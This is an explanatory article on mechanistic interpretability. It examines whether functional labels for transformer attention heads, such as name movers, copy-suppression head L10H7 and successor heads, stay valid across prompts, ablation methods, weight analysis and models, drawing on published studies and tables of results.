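# The stability of functional labels for attention heads

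## What attention heads do and how they get their labels

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, that move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 of them, and Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have given many heads functional labels, which are names for the job each head seems to do, such as "induction head" or "name mover". They usually assign a label after observing a head on a narrow set of texts, sometimes no more than a few sentence templates, and the label tends to remain in use. Experiments are needed to determine whether it still fits on other texts, after other heads are removed, after further training or in another model, and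 the answer depends a good deal on what "role" means.

Researchers were labeling attention heads before the current names came into use. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) sorted the important heads of translation models into three groups. A head was positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picked the most common distance between the two. The third kind was a head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The researchers then trained the models to use as few heads as possible, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian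 model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. This early work already considered both where a head attends and what the model loses without it, two kinds of evidence that do not always agree.

### Inside a head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Each layer also has an MLP block, which processes every position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the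 token is more likely to come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, broke a head's work into three steps. At every position *j* the head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector. At the current position *i* it takes a weighted average of these value vectors, with attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are never negative and add up to one. A last matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream. In one line, the head's output at position *i* is

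$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention weights come from two further matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position. Researchers call the combination of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. They call the product $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs together.

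A head's four matrices stay fixed after training, so it applies the same QK and OV circuits to every text. Its behaviour changes only because the vectors it reads change. For a head in layer 10, those vectors contain everything the ten earlier layers have added, so they can differ a lot from one text to another.

### From attention to an effect on the answer

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Predicting that name is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) labelled 26 heads of GPT-2 Small on this task. A convenient measure of success is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

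Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's output makes its own contribution to that difference. To calculate a head's contribution, we take the vector it would write if it attended only to "Mary" and measure how far that vector raises "Mary" over "John". We do the same for every other position, multiply each result by the head's attention weight for that position, and add up the products. The numbers below are made up.

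| Position | Attention weight | Effect of the written value on the logit difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.6 | +5 | +3.0 |
| first "John" | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| second "John" | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| all other tokens | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +2.2 |

The total, +2.2, is the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. (A normalisation step just before the output rescales everything, so on a real model such figures are approximate.)

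The head's direct effect depends on both its attention pattern and its OV circuit. If the head attends mostly to the first "John", with weights of 0.1 on "Mary", 0.6 on the first "John" and 0.1 on the second, the direct effect becomes 0.5 − 2.4 − 0.4 = −2.3, although the OV circuit is unchanged. Keeping the original weights from the table but reversing the signs in the third column gives a direct effect of −2.2.

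### How researchers arrive at a label

The easiest evidence to get is a plot of the attention weights, but it can mislead. A head with nothing to match often attends to some default token whose value vector is tiny, so Elhage and colleagues scaled each weight by the length of its value vector. A more serious problem is that a large weight may not matter to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field learned this. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often changed little. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, gives a recent example. Of the heads it compared, L26H12 showed the largest shift in attention across three types of sycophancy but had no causal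 role in them. The shift was a consequence of information already in the residual stream.

Direct logit attribution computes the sign and size of every head's direct effect from a single run of the model. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses it as a first screen, before using interventions to separate the heads that support an answer from those that suppress it. The method misses effects that pass through other heads, so a head that only redirects the attention of a later head may have a direct effect near zero.

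Ablation catches such cases because it replaces a head's output and then runs the rest of the model. The choice of replacement is not obvious. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output on a given text as a reference average μ plus a deviation δ that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both, but later layers may depend on the average. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation, one of several variants in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), substitutes the head's output on another text drawn at random.

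A head's measured importance is always relative to what replaces its output, so the choice of reference texts matters too. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information the task depends on.

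Activation patching makes the replacement more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one head's output with the saved version, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the queries of a particular later head. Heads in between keep their original outputs, and everything after the destination responds to the change as it normally would.

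The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (noising) tests whether the head is necessary there, and inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, noising one has no effect because the other still works, so a researcher who only noised each head in turn would conclude that neither mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre will identify heads that handle the landmark, but not heads that detect that the sentence is in English, since both prompts are in English.

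### One sentence through the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues combined nearly all of these tools. They built IOI sentences from 15 templates and common first names. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers then worked backwards from the output, though the result is easier to follow from the input onwards.

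Processing starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads supply the same information less directly. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to the B that followed the first and raises the score of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on repeated random tokens. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it to the current position, so that an induction head can find the B by the A in front of it.

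In the example, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Although "went" is no use as an answer here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the next group of heads in the chain. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The researchers did not work out how the heads encode position, and they noted that this function differs from the one induction heads are named for.

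The next group acts at the last token, "to", where the model produces its answer. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output feeds into the name movers' queries and steers their attention away from "John". This output carries two signals, one for the name and one for its position, and the positional signal is stronger.

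In the last step, the name movers attend from "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and then through the output matrix. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

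Negative name movers attend in the same way as name movers but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less likely to be confidently wrong. They discovered backup name movers by accident, when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over.

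The finished circuit, the set of heads and connections that the researchers think perform the task, achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers used quite different evidence to label its heads.

| Label | Heads | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0 (less clearly L0H10) | attention to an earlier copy of the token, for the first two also on random tokens |
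| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | path patching into the induction heads' keys; attention on random tokens |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9 (less clearly L5H8, L5H9) | attention and copying on repeated random tokens |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | path patching into the name movers' queries |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | direct effect, attention to names, copying through the OV circuit |
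| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | negative direct effect, reversed copying |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | direct effect after ablation of the name movers |

The eight backup heads in the last row share a label but do not all behave alike. They are the heads outside the other groups whose effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, and what they attend to and write played no part in the selection. Four of them behave much like name movers. Of the others, L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

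### Four meanings of "the same role"

A claim that a head keeps its role from one setting to another can therefore mean at least four things.

- It has the same attention pattern. A name mover in this sense still attends from the last token to the indirect object.
- It has the same written output, in the sense that it writes the same kind of thing given what it attends to. A name mover still writes a copy of the attended name, whichever name that is.
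- It has the same causal effect on the answer. Ablating or patching it still moves the logit difference in the same direction and by a similar amount.
- It has the same inputs and outputs within a circuit. It still takes its instructions from the same earlier heads and passes its result to the same later components.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that these can change separately in a single set of heads. They ran the model on ordinary IOI sentences but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, so that Mary gave John the drink. The name movers then attended to the first "John" instead of the indirect object, and copied it. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means that the model predicted the wrong name about as strongly as it had predicted the right one. The name movers' effect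 on the answer had reversed, but their calculation was the same as before with the attention moved to "John". They still copied what they attended to, used input from the S-inhibition heads and wrote to the output. Whether they were still name movers depends on which of these properties defines the label.

A newer paper, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026), forced the output of a name mover to chosen values and then altered an S-inhibition head, to see whether the same output would affect the answer more or less. The name mover's effect on the answer changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, though single cases reached much higher, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes. Forcing the output shuts off the route through the name mover's attention, which is the route involved in the experiment with swapped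 roles. The two results suggest that in this circuit the unstable part is where the name mover attends. The effect of a given output on the answer stays nearly constant, at least on the prompts and head pairs tested.

Outside a single well-studied circuit, the meanings of a label can differ even more. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters a pattern-completion task, in which AAABAAA should continue with B. They used the name "novelty heads" for heads that attend to the odd one out, here the lone B, and said that the name describes attention and makes no claim about function. In the average model, 46.7% of heads matched this profile. Removing the best matches did less damage than removing the same number of heads at random; with 30% of heads removed, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than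 after random removal. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight other tasks, from prose to retrieval, and removing novelty heads was no more damaging than random removal on any of them. The attention pattern is real and recurs across models, but it is a worse guide than random selection to which heads the answer depends on.

Sameness within a circuit is the hardest of the four to establish, because the list of connections depends partly on the procedure that produced it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search several times on the same copying task with the same kind of input. The searches returned different sets of connections, but the resulting circuits carried out the same computation. If a head has different connections in a second circuit diagram, its function may have changed, or the search may have found another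 equally good diagram.

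## Labels read from a head's weights

Attention plots and patching results depend on the prompt, but a head's weights do not, so a label read from the weights ought to hold for any text. Wang and colleagues used the OV circuit to check that name movers copy names. For the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, they reversed the circuit's sign and found the attended name among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. But the check covered only names, and it measured what the heads write, not when they attend to a name.

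To widen the check, researchers feed every token in the vocabulary to the OV circuit, one at a time. The results show how far the head would raise or lower the logit of each possible output token if it attended only to the token fed in. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 numbers without running the model on any text. These inputs are idealised, because a head in a late layer never reads a bare token vector. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because they considered weight analysis much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks.

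### Copy suppression in L10H7

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed the weights of head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small and tested their analysis on OpenWebText, an open-source replica of GPT-2's training text. They concluded that the head has one main role across all of that text, a three-step process they called copy suppression.

1. **Prior copying.** Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
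2. **Attention.** L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression.** L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" come out on top.

Without L10H7, the model finishes the phrase with a second "love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the blog post that accompanied the paper.

To see how common this was, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. They used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix early, to read the model's provisional predictions just before the head. In 80% of the sample, a token already in the text was among the top ten provisional predictions, received one of L10H7's two largest attention weights, and was among the ten tokens whose scores L10H7 lowered most.

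The weights of L10H7 showed a similar pattern. To analyze the OV circuit, the researchers represented each token by the output of the first MLP block, which they found to be a better stand-in than the raw token vector. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "their" and "the". The pattern held nearly as often in real text. When L10H7 gave a token in OpenWebText more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

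For the QK circuit they needed an input that stands for "the model is about to predict *love*". The output matrix contains one vector $u_p$ for each token *p*, and the more of that vector the residual stream contains, the higher the logit of *p*. So they used $u_p$ as the input to the query and the first MLP block's output for a token *t*, written $e_t$, as the input to the key. The head's attention score is then

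$$(W_Q\, u_p)^\top (W_K\, e_t)$$

For 95.72% of tokens $p$, the highest-scoring token $t$ was $p$ itself, so a prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love" in the text. The match became much weaker when the researchers used $e_p$ instead of $u_p$ as the query input, which suggests that L10H7 responds to predictions. This test matters because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, so a head that matches identical tokens, as duplicate-token heads do, could also have produced the high scores.

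### How much of the head's effect this explains

Both results use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also built a test for real text, copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). It removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The test has two parts, which can also be run separately. The OV part takes the vector that the head writes from each attended position and keeps only the component that lowers the model's prediction of the token at that position. The QK part keeps the head's output from a position only if the token there is among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model already predicts most strongly, and replaces the output from other positions with averages.

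They compared the result with an ordinary mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $\pi$ and its probabilities $\pi'$ under the ablation, $\sum_i \pi_i \log(\pi_i/\pi'_i)$. It is zero when the two are identical, and the bars denote averages over OpenWebText. If the average divergence were 0.100 under mean ablation and 0.023 under CSPA, the mechanism would explain 77% of the effect.

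The actual figure was 76.9%. The OV part alone gave 81.1% and the QK part alone 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, CSPA explained 88.1%.

The remaining 23% may reflect the same function rather than a second one. When L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the single most suppressed in 42% of cases. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a family of related words. The OV part of the ablation keeps only the effect in the direction of the exact token, so it probably discards some of the suppression of related words.

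The QK figure should be read more cautiously, because the ablation keeps the attention weights that L10H7 computed and only drops some positions. The score of 95.2% shows that the attention that matters goes to strongly predicted tokens, but not whether the predictions cause the attention. McDougall and colleagues tested that by recomputing the attention to each token from only the part of the residual stream along that token's output vector. This recovered just 25% of the effect. Adding the vectors of related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised it to 61%. Something else in the residual stream also affects where the head attends, and the researchers do not know what it represents. Where the reconstruction failed worst, the head was usually attending to a capitalised word. They took this as a sign that the reconstruction had missed some copy suppression,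 not that L10H7 was doing an unrelated job. They also say that they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy, or how strongly.

The headline percentage also depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely. The researchers also measured loss, the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. The mechanism explained 82% of the net change in loss but only 45% of the absolute change, which counts help and harm alike. L10H7 worsens the prediction in almost as many places as it improves it. No other head in layers 9 to 11 scored as high under CSPA, but the OV and QK ablations recovered more than half the effect of many of them. A score of 50% would therefore be poor evidence that a head suppresses copies, and the case for L10H7 depends on both its high score and the results from its weights.

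### One mechanism under several narrow labels

Before this study, L10H7 fitted two labels, each from a different artificial task. It was a negative name mover on IOI sentences. On repeated random tokens, it behaved like what Olsson and colleagues called an "anti-copying prefix search" head and McDougall and colleagues called an anti-induction head. After "Barack Obama … Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and makes the model less likely to predict it next.

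Copy suppression accounts for both. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction. In a repeated sequence, the induction heads predict the token that came next last time, and L10H7 lowers that prediction too. The head doesn't need to detect an indirect object or a repeated prefix. McDougall and colleagues tested the IOI case by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. L10H7's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" fell to 0.08 of its attention, and L11H10's vanished. Copy suppression is also one cause of self-repair, because a head that suppresses copies has nothing to suppress once the copying heads are removed.

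To test the link to anti-induction, they scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on each task. This is good evidence for L10H7 but only suggestive for the other heads, because the correlation leaves out any head that does one job without the other. The team also reported in the accompanying blog post that they found no head in larger models that fitted the mechanism as cleanly as L10H7.

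A third label may belong to the same group. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) examined heads that seem to promote a model's own knowledge when the prompt contradicts it, and found that they suppress copied text in general. Strengthening these heads could suppress a correct fact as well as a false one, which should not happen if they favoured facts. Their behaviour also varied with the subject of the prompt, especially in larger models, so even the broader label does not fit them uniformly.

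### Scoring every head for a list of relations

The work on L10H7 took a team of researchers a whole project, and GPT-2 Small has 143 other heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, automated the OV half of the analysis in a method called MAPS. They start with a relation *R*, such as country to capital, and a list $D_R$ of token pairs that express it, such as (France, Paris). For each head they calculate the table *M* of scores from every attended token to every output token. The head's score for the relation is the share of pairs in which the right output is among the *k* highest in the attended token's row $m_s$:

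$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

For most relations, *k* was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. Reversing the sign of the row gives a score for suppressing the relation. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. That threshold is low, but random matrices with a similar spread of values almost never reached it. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. In the other five models, no random matrices did.

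They scored 20 relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models. The relations were algorithmic (such as copying a name), factual, linguistic or translation. To test whether the scores matter to the output, they set the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last token of a prompt. Removing 75 heads from Pythia 12B cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but did not affect two control tasks. Removing 75 random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. But in Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads for the noun-to-pronoun relation changed nothing. The removed groups are also much larger than the sets of labelled heads, because they include every head with a score above zero, up to a limit. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads scored high enough to be labelled for capitals. The test therefore supports the ranking as a whole more than the label of any single head.

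In GPT-2 Small, MAPS recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 more heads that copy names, only six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. Each of the five known heads was found to implement many other relations too. This may still be consistent with the claim that L10H7 has one main role, because a head that suppresses a whole family of related words could get separate scores for suppressing comparatives, superlatives and past tenses. Whether such a head has one role or several depends partly on how finely the list divides the relations.

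Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share that implemented relations from two or more of the four categories was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Elhelo and Geva describe this as a general decline with model size, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception that may be due to its architecture, in which groups of heads share some of their weights. But the share did not change with size within the Pythia or Llama family, so differences between families could explain the whole pattern.

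Elhelo and Geva also found that the best head for a given relation tends to score similarly across models, which they take as support for the idea that different networks learn similar functions. One exception is the best head for capitals, which scored 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.97 in both Pythia models, but 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B.

A fixed list will miss any relation not on it. So for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head transforms most strongly and asked GPT-4o to describe what the head maps them to. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of heads. For example, L16H11 in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as week to month and month to year. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases, and most of its errors were cases where it described a pattern that the reviewers could not see.

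### From the table to a real prompt

To test whether the scores predict what heads do when the model runs, Elhelo and Geva put each token into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about England", and measured which tokens each head promoted at the last position. They did this twice, first forcing each head to attend only to that token and then letting it attend normally. The table gives the correlation, across heads, between the score from the weights and the score from the prompts.

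| Model | Name copying: forced → free | Country to capital: forced → free | Word to last letter: forced → free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.61 → 0.20 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.94 → 0.62 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.44 → 0.43 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.86 → 0.57 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.36 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.66 → 0.39 |

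With forced attention, the weights predict name copying and capitals very well. Free attention barely changes the result for capitals but lowers the result for name copying considerably in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The steep fall for last letters in GPT-2 XL is weak evidence that context can change what a head does, because the best head for that relation scored only 0.05, too low for the label to apply to any head. The fall in Llama-3.1 8B is better evidence, because the best head there scored 0.27.

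L8H11, a head in GPT-2 Small, can copy names on any prompt, but it does so much more often on some prompts than on others. Its weights give it a score of 0.88 for copying names. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it copied the name only 23% of the time. When the prompt first showed two other names being copied ("John->John; Donna->Donna"), it copied the name 92% of the time. Elhelo and Geva attribute such differences to attention. Among the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled, scores from the weights correlated with behaviour at 0.94 once attention was restricted to the name.

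### What the rest of the model supplies

A head's weights thus determine how it maps an attended token to an output, but not where it attends or what earlier layers have written at that position. Earlier layers can write much that a table of token pairs cannot express. For example, MAPS has no entry for positional information, which is the main contribution of the duplicate-token and induction heads to the IOI circuit. It also finds fewer patterns in early layers, possibly because those layers do not yet work in terms of output tokens.

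A head may have the right weights for a label but lack the input that the label assumes. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them, with similar QK circuits, much as in GPT-2. The two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot take the copying head's prediction as input, and the first of McDougall and colleagues' three steps is missing.

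Early in training, Pythia models go through a period in which they prefer the repeated name on the IOI task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, took the head that most suppresses that name in the finished model and transplanted its final weights into the early version. Across three model sizes, this produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement in logit difference that full training brings. Much of the function therefore transfers with the weights of one head. The shortfall could come from other heads that had not yet developed or from the unfamiliar input that the transplanted head received, and the overall figure does not separate the two.

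A single head may also be the wrong unit to read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights of an attention layer into smaller components without assuming that each belongs to one head. Most of the components of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had non-zero weights in every head of the layer, and none was confined to one head. The paper calls this weak evidence for computations that span several heads, because a non-zero weight may have little effect. If such computations do span several heads, a table made from one head's QK circuit would capture only part of the computation that decides where the model attends. McDougall and colleagues also found that computation the hardest part of L10H7 to explain.

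## Heads that do several jobs on ordinary text

A head's weights limit what it can write, and a set of IOI sentences shows what it does in one situation. To learn what it does the rest of the time, researchers run the model on a broad sample of text and examine the head at many positions. For the copy-suppression head, L10H7, one mechanism explained about three quarters of its effect on OpenWebText. But most other heads examined this way look polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated jobs in different contexts. The number of jobs is harder to establish because it depends on how broadly one describes each job.

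### Three behaviours in one small head

Some of the first direct evidence came from L1H4, a head in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Researchers studying how this model completes Python docstrings noticed that L1H4 behaved as an induction head in one part of a prompt and as a loose previous-token head in another. They then sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, each holding the attention weights from one position.

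The researchers classified a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attention to the last few tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start or end of a text. Many rows fitted no category. At two tokens for a new line and its indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified, and they believed that most of these showed attention to an earlier line with a bigger indentation.

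To test whether these behaviours affected the model's predictions, they wrote prompts that called for each one. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the start-of-text marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top predictions: normal → ablated | Mean probability of the right token: normal → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
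| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attention to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same replacement at other positions made little difference, so each loss came from what the head did at that one position. The experiment is good evidence that the model relies on L1H4 for at least three jobs. It provides little evidence about how often the model does so, because the researchers designed the prompts so that the model would need the head.

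### A successor head that completes acronyms

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured a successor head's contribution on real text. Such a head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They assigned the label from the weights. For tokens from eight series, including numbers, months and letters, they passed each token through the first MLP block and the head's OV circuit, and checked whether its successor scored higher than every other token in the series. A head that passed for more than half of the tokens counted as a successor head. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-scoring head was L12H0.

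They then took 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and replaced the direct effect of L12H0 with its average. Where this raised the model's loss, they checked whether the case fitted one of four behaviours. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four. The rest came from completing acronyms (such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager ("), copying earlier tokens, and predicting a later item in a series that was not the immediate successor, such as "third" when the head attended to "first".

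So a label with good support in the weights covers well under half of what this head contributes to predictions. The shares are rough, because the sorting rules use only the tokens the head attended to and the next token, not the head's output. For example, a case counted as copying if the next token had appeared earlier and was among the five tokens the head attended to most.

The head may also have fewer than four separate jobs. Its OV circuit generally favours later items in a series over earlier ones, so succession and the "greater than" behaviour could be a single mechanism. The acronym behaviour is harder to explain this way, since matching a word to its first letter has nothing to do with order.

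### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

L1H4 and L12H0 could be unusual. To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features are active only on one recognisable kind of text. For instance, one feature in a small model is active when "board" should come next by induction.

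The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer. Its input was the output of all 12 heads, taken before multiplication by $W_O$ and joined end to end. Each head contributes 64 numbers, so a feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has 768 entries and splits into 12 slices, one per head. The relative length of a slice indicates how much of feature *i* comes from head *k*:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

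If all heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.08. L7H9 has a share of 0.49 in one feature of its layer, so that feature comes largely from a single head. Some other features are spread more evenly across heads. In a layer-2 feature that is active after the name "Dave", the two largest shares are 0.18 for L2H2 and 0.17 for L2H4.

For each head, an annotator inspected the ten features in which the head had the largest shares and judged whether they were related. All ten were related in 14 heads, and all but one or two were related in another eight. In four heads, the features fell into two clear groups. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads, all except the 14, perform at least two tasks. The figure would be 85% if the eight heads with one or two unrelated features also counted as single-purpose.

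The researchers checked one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoders. Its top features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of a shortened web link. The researchers built a set of artificial prompts for each job and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both sets. On IOI sentences, this head is a backup name mover that copies both names. Copying digits and copying names could be described as the same job, but predicting the characters in a link is different because they need not have appeared earlier. The check confirms that L10H2 is polysemantic, but it covers only one of the 130 heads the survey classed that way.

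L10H7 does not seem to be among the 14 candidates. The paper's table of notable heads marks 11 of them and does not list L10H7. This is weak evidence against copy suppression as the head's main role. In the same study, Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 10 that lower the score of a token already in the text, and L10H7 contributed most to these features. They also found that the autoencoders for the late layers reproduced the model's behaviour on IOI sentences poorly, and suspected that the missing features belonged to the negative name movers.

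The same table makes it possible to compare the roles of several heads on IOI sentences with their main features on ordinary text.

| Head | Label on IOI sentences | Main features on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | duplicate tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | previous token (all 10) |
| L6H9 | Induction | induction |
| L9H9 | Name mover | copying, usually names, with some induction |
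| L7H9 | S-inhibition | phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | specific concepts, such as things done to eyes |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | physical and spatial properties |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | official titles |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | completions of capital letters |

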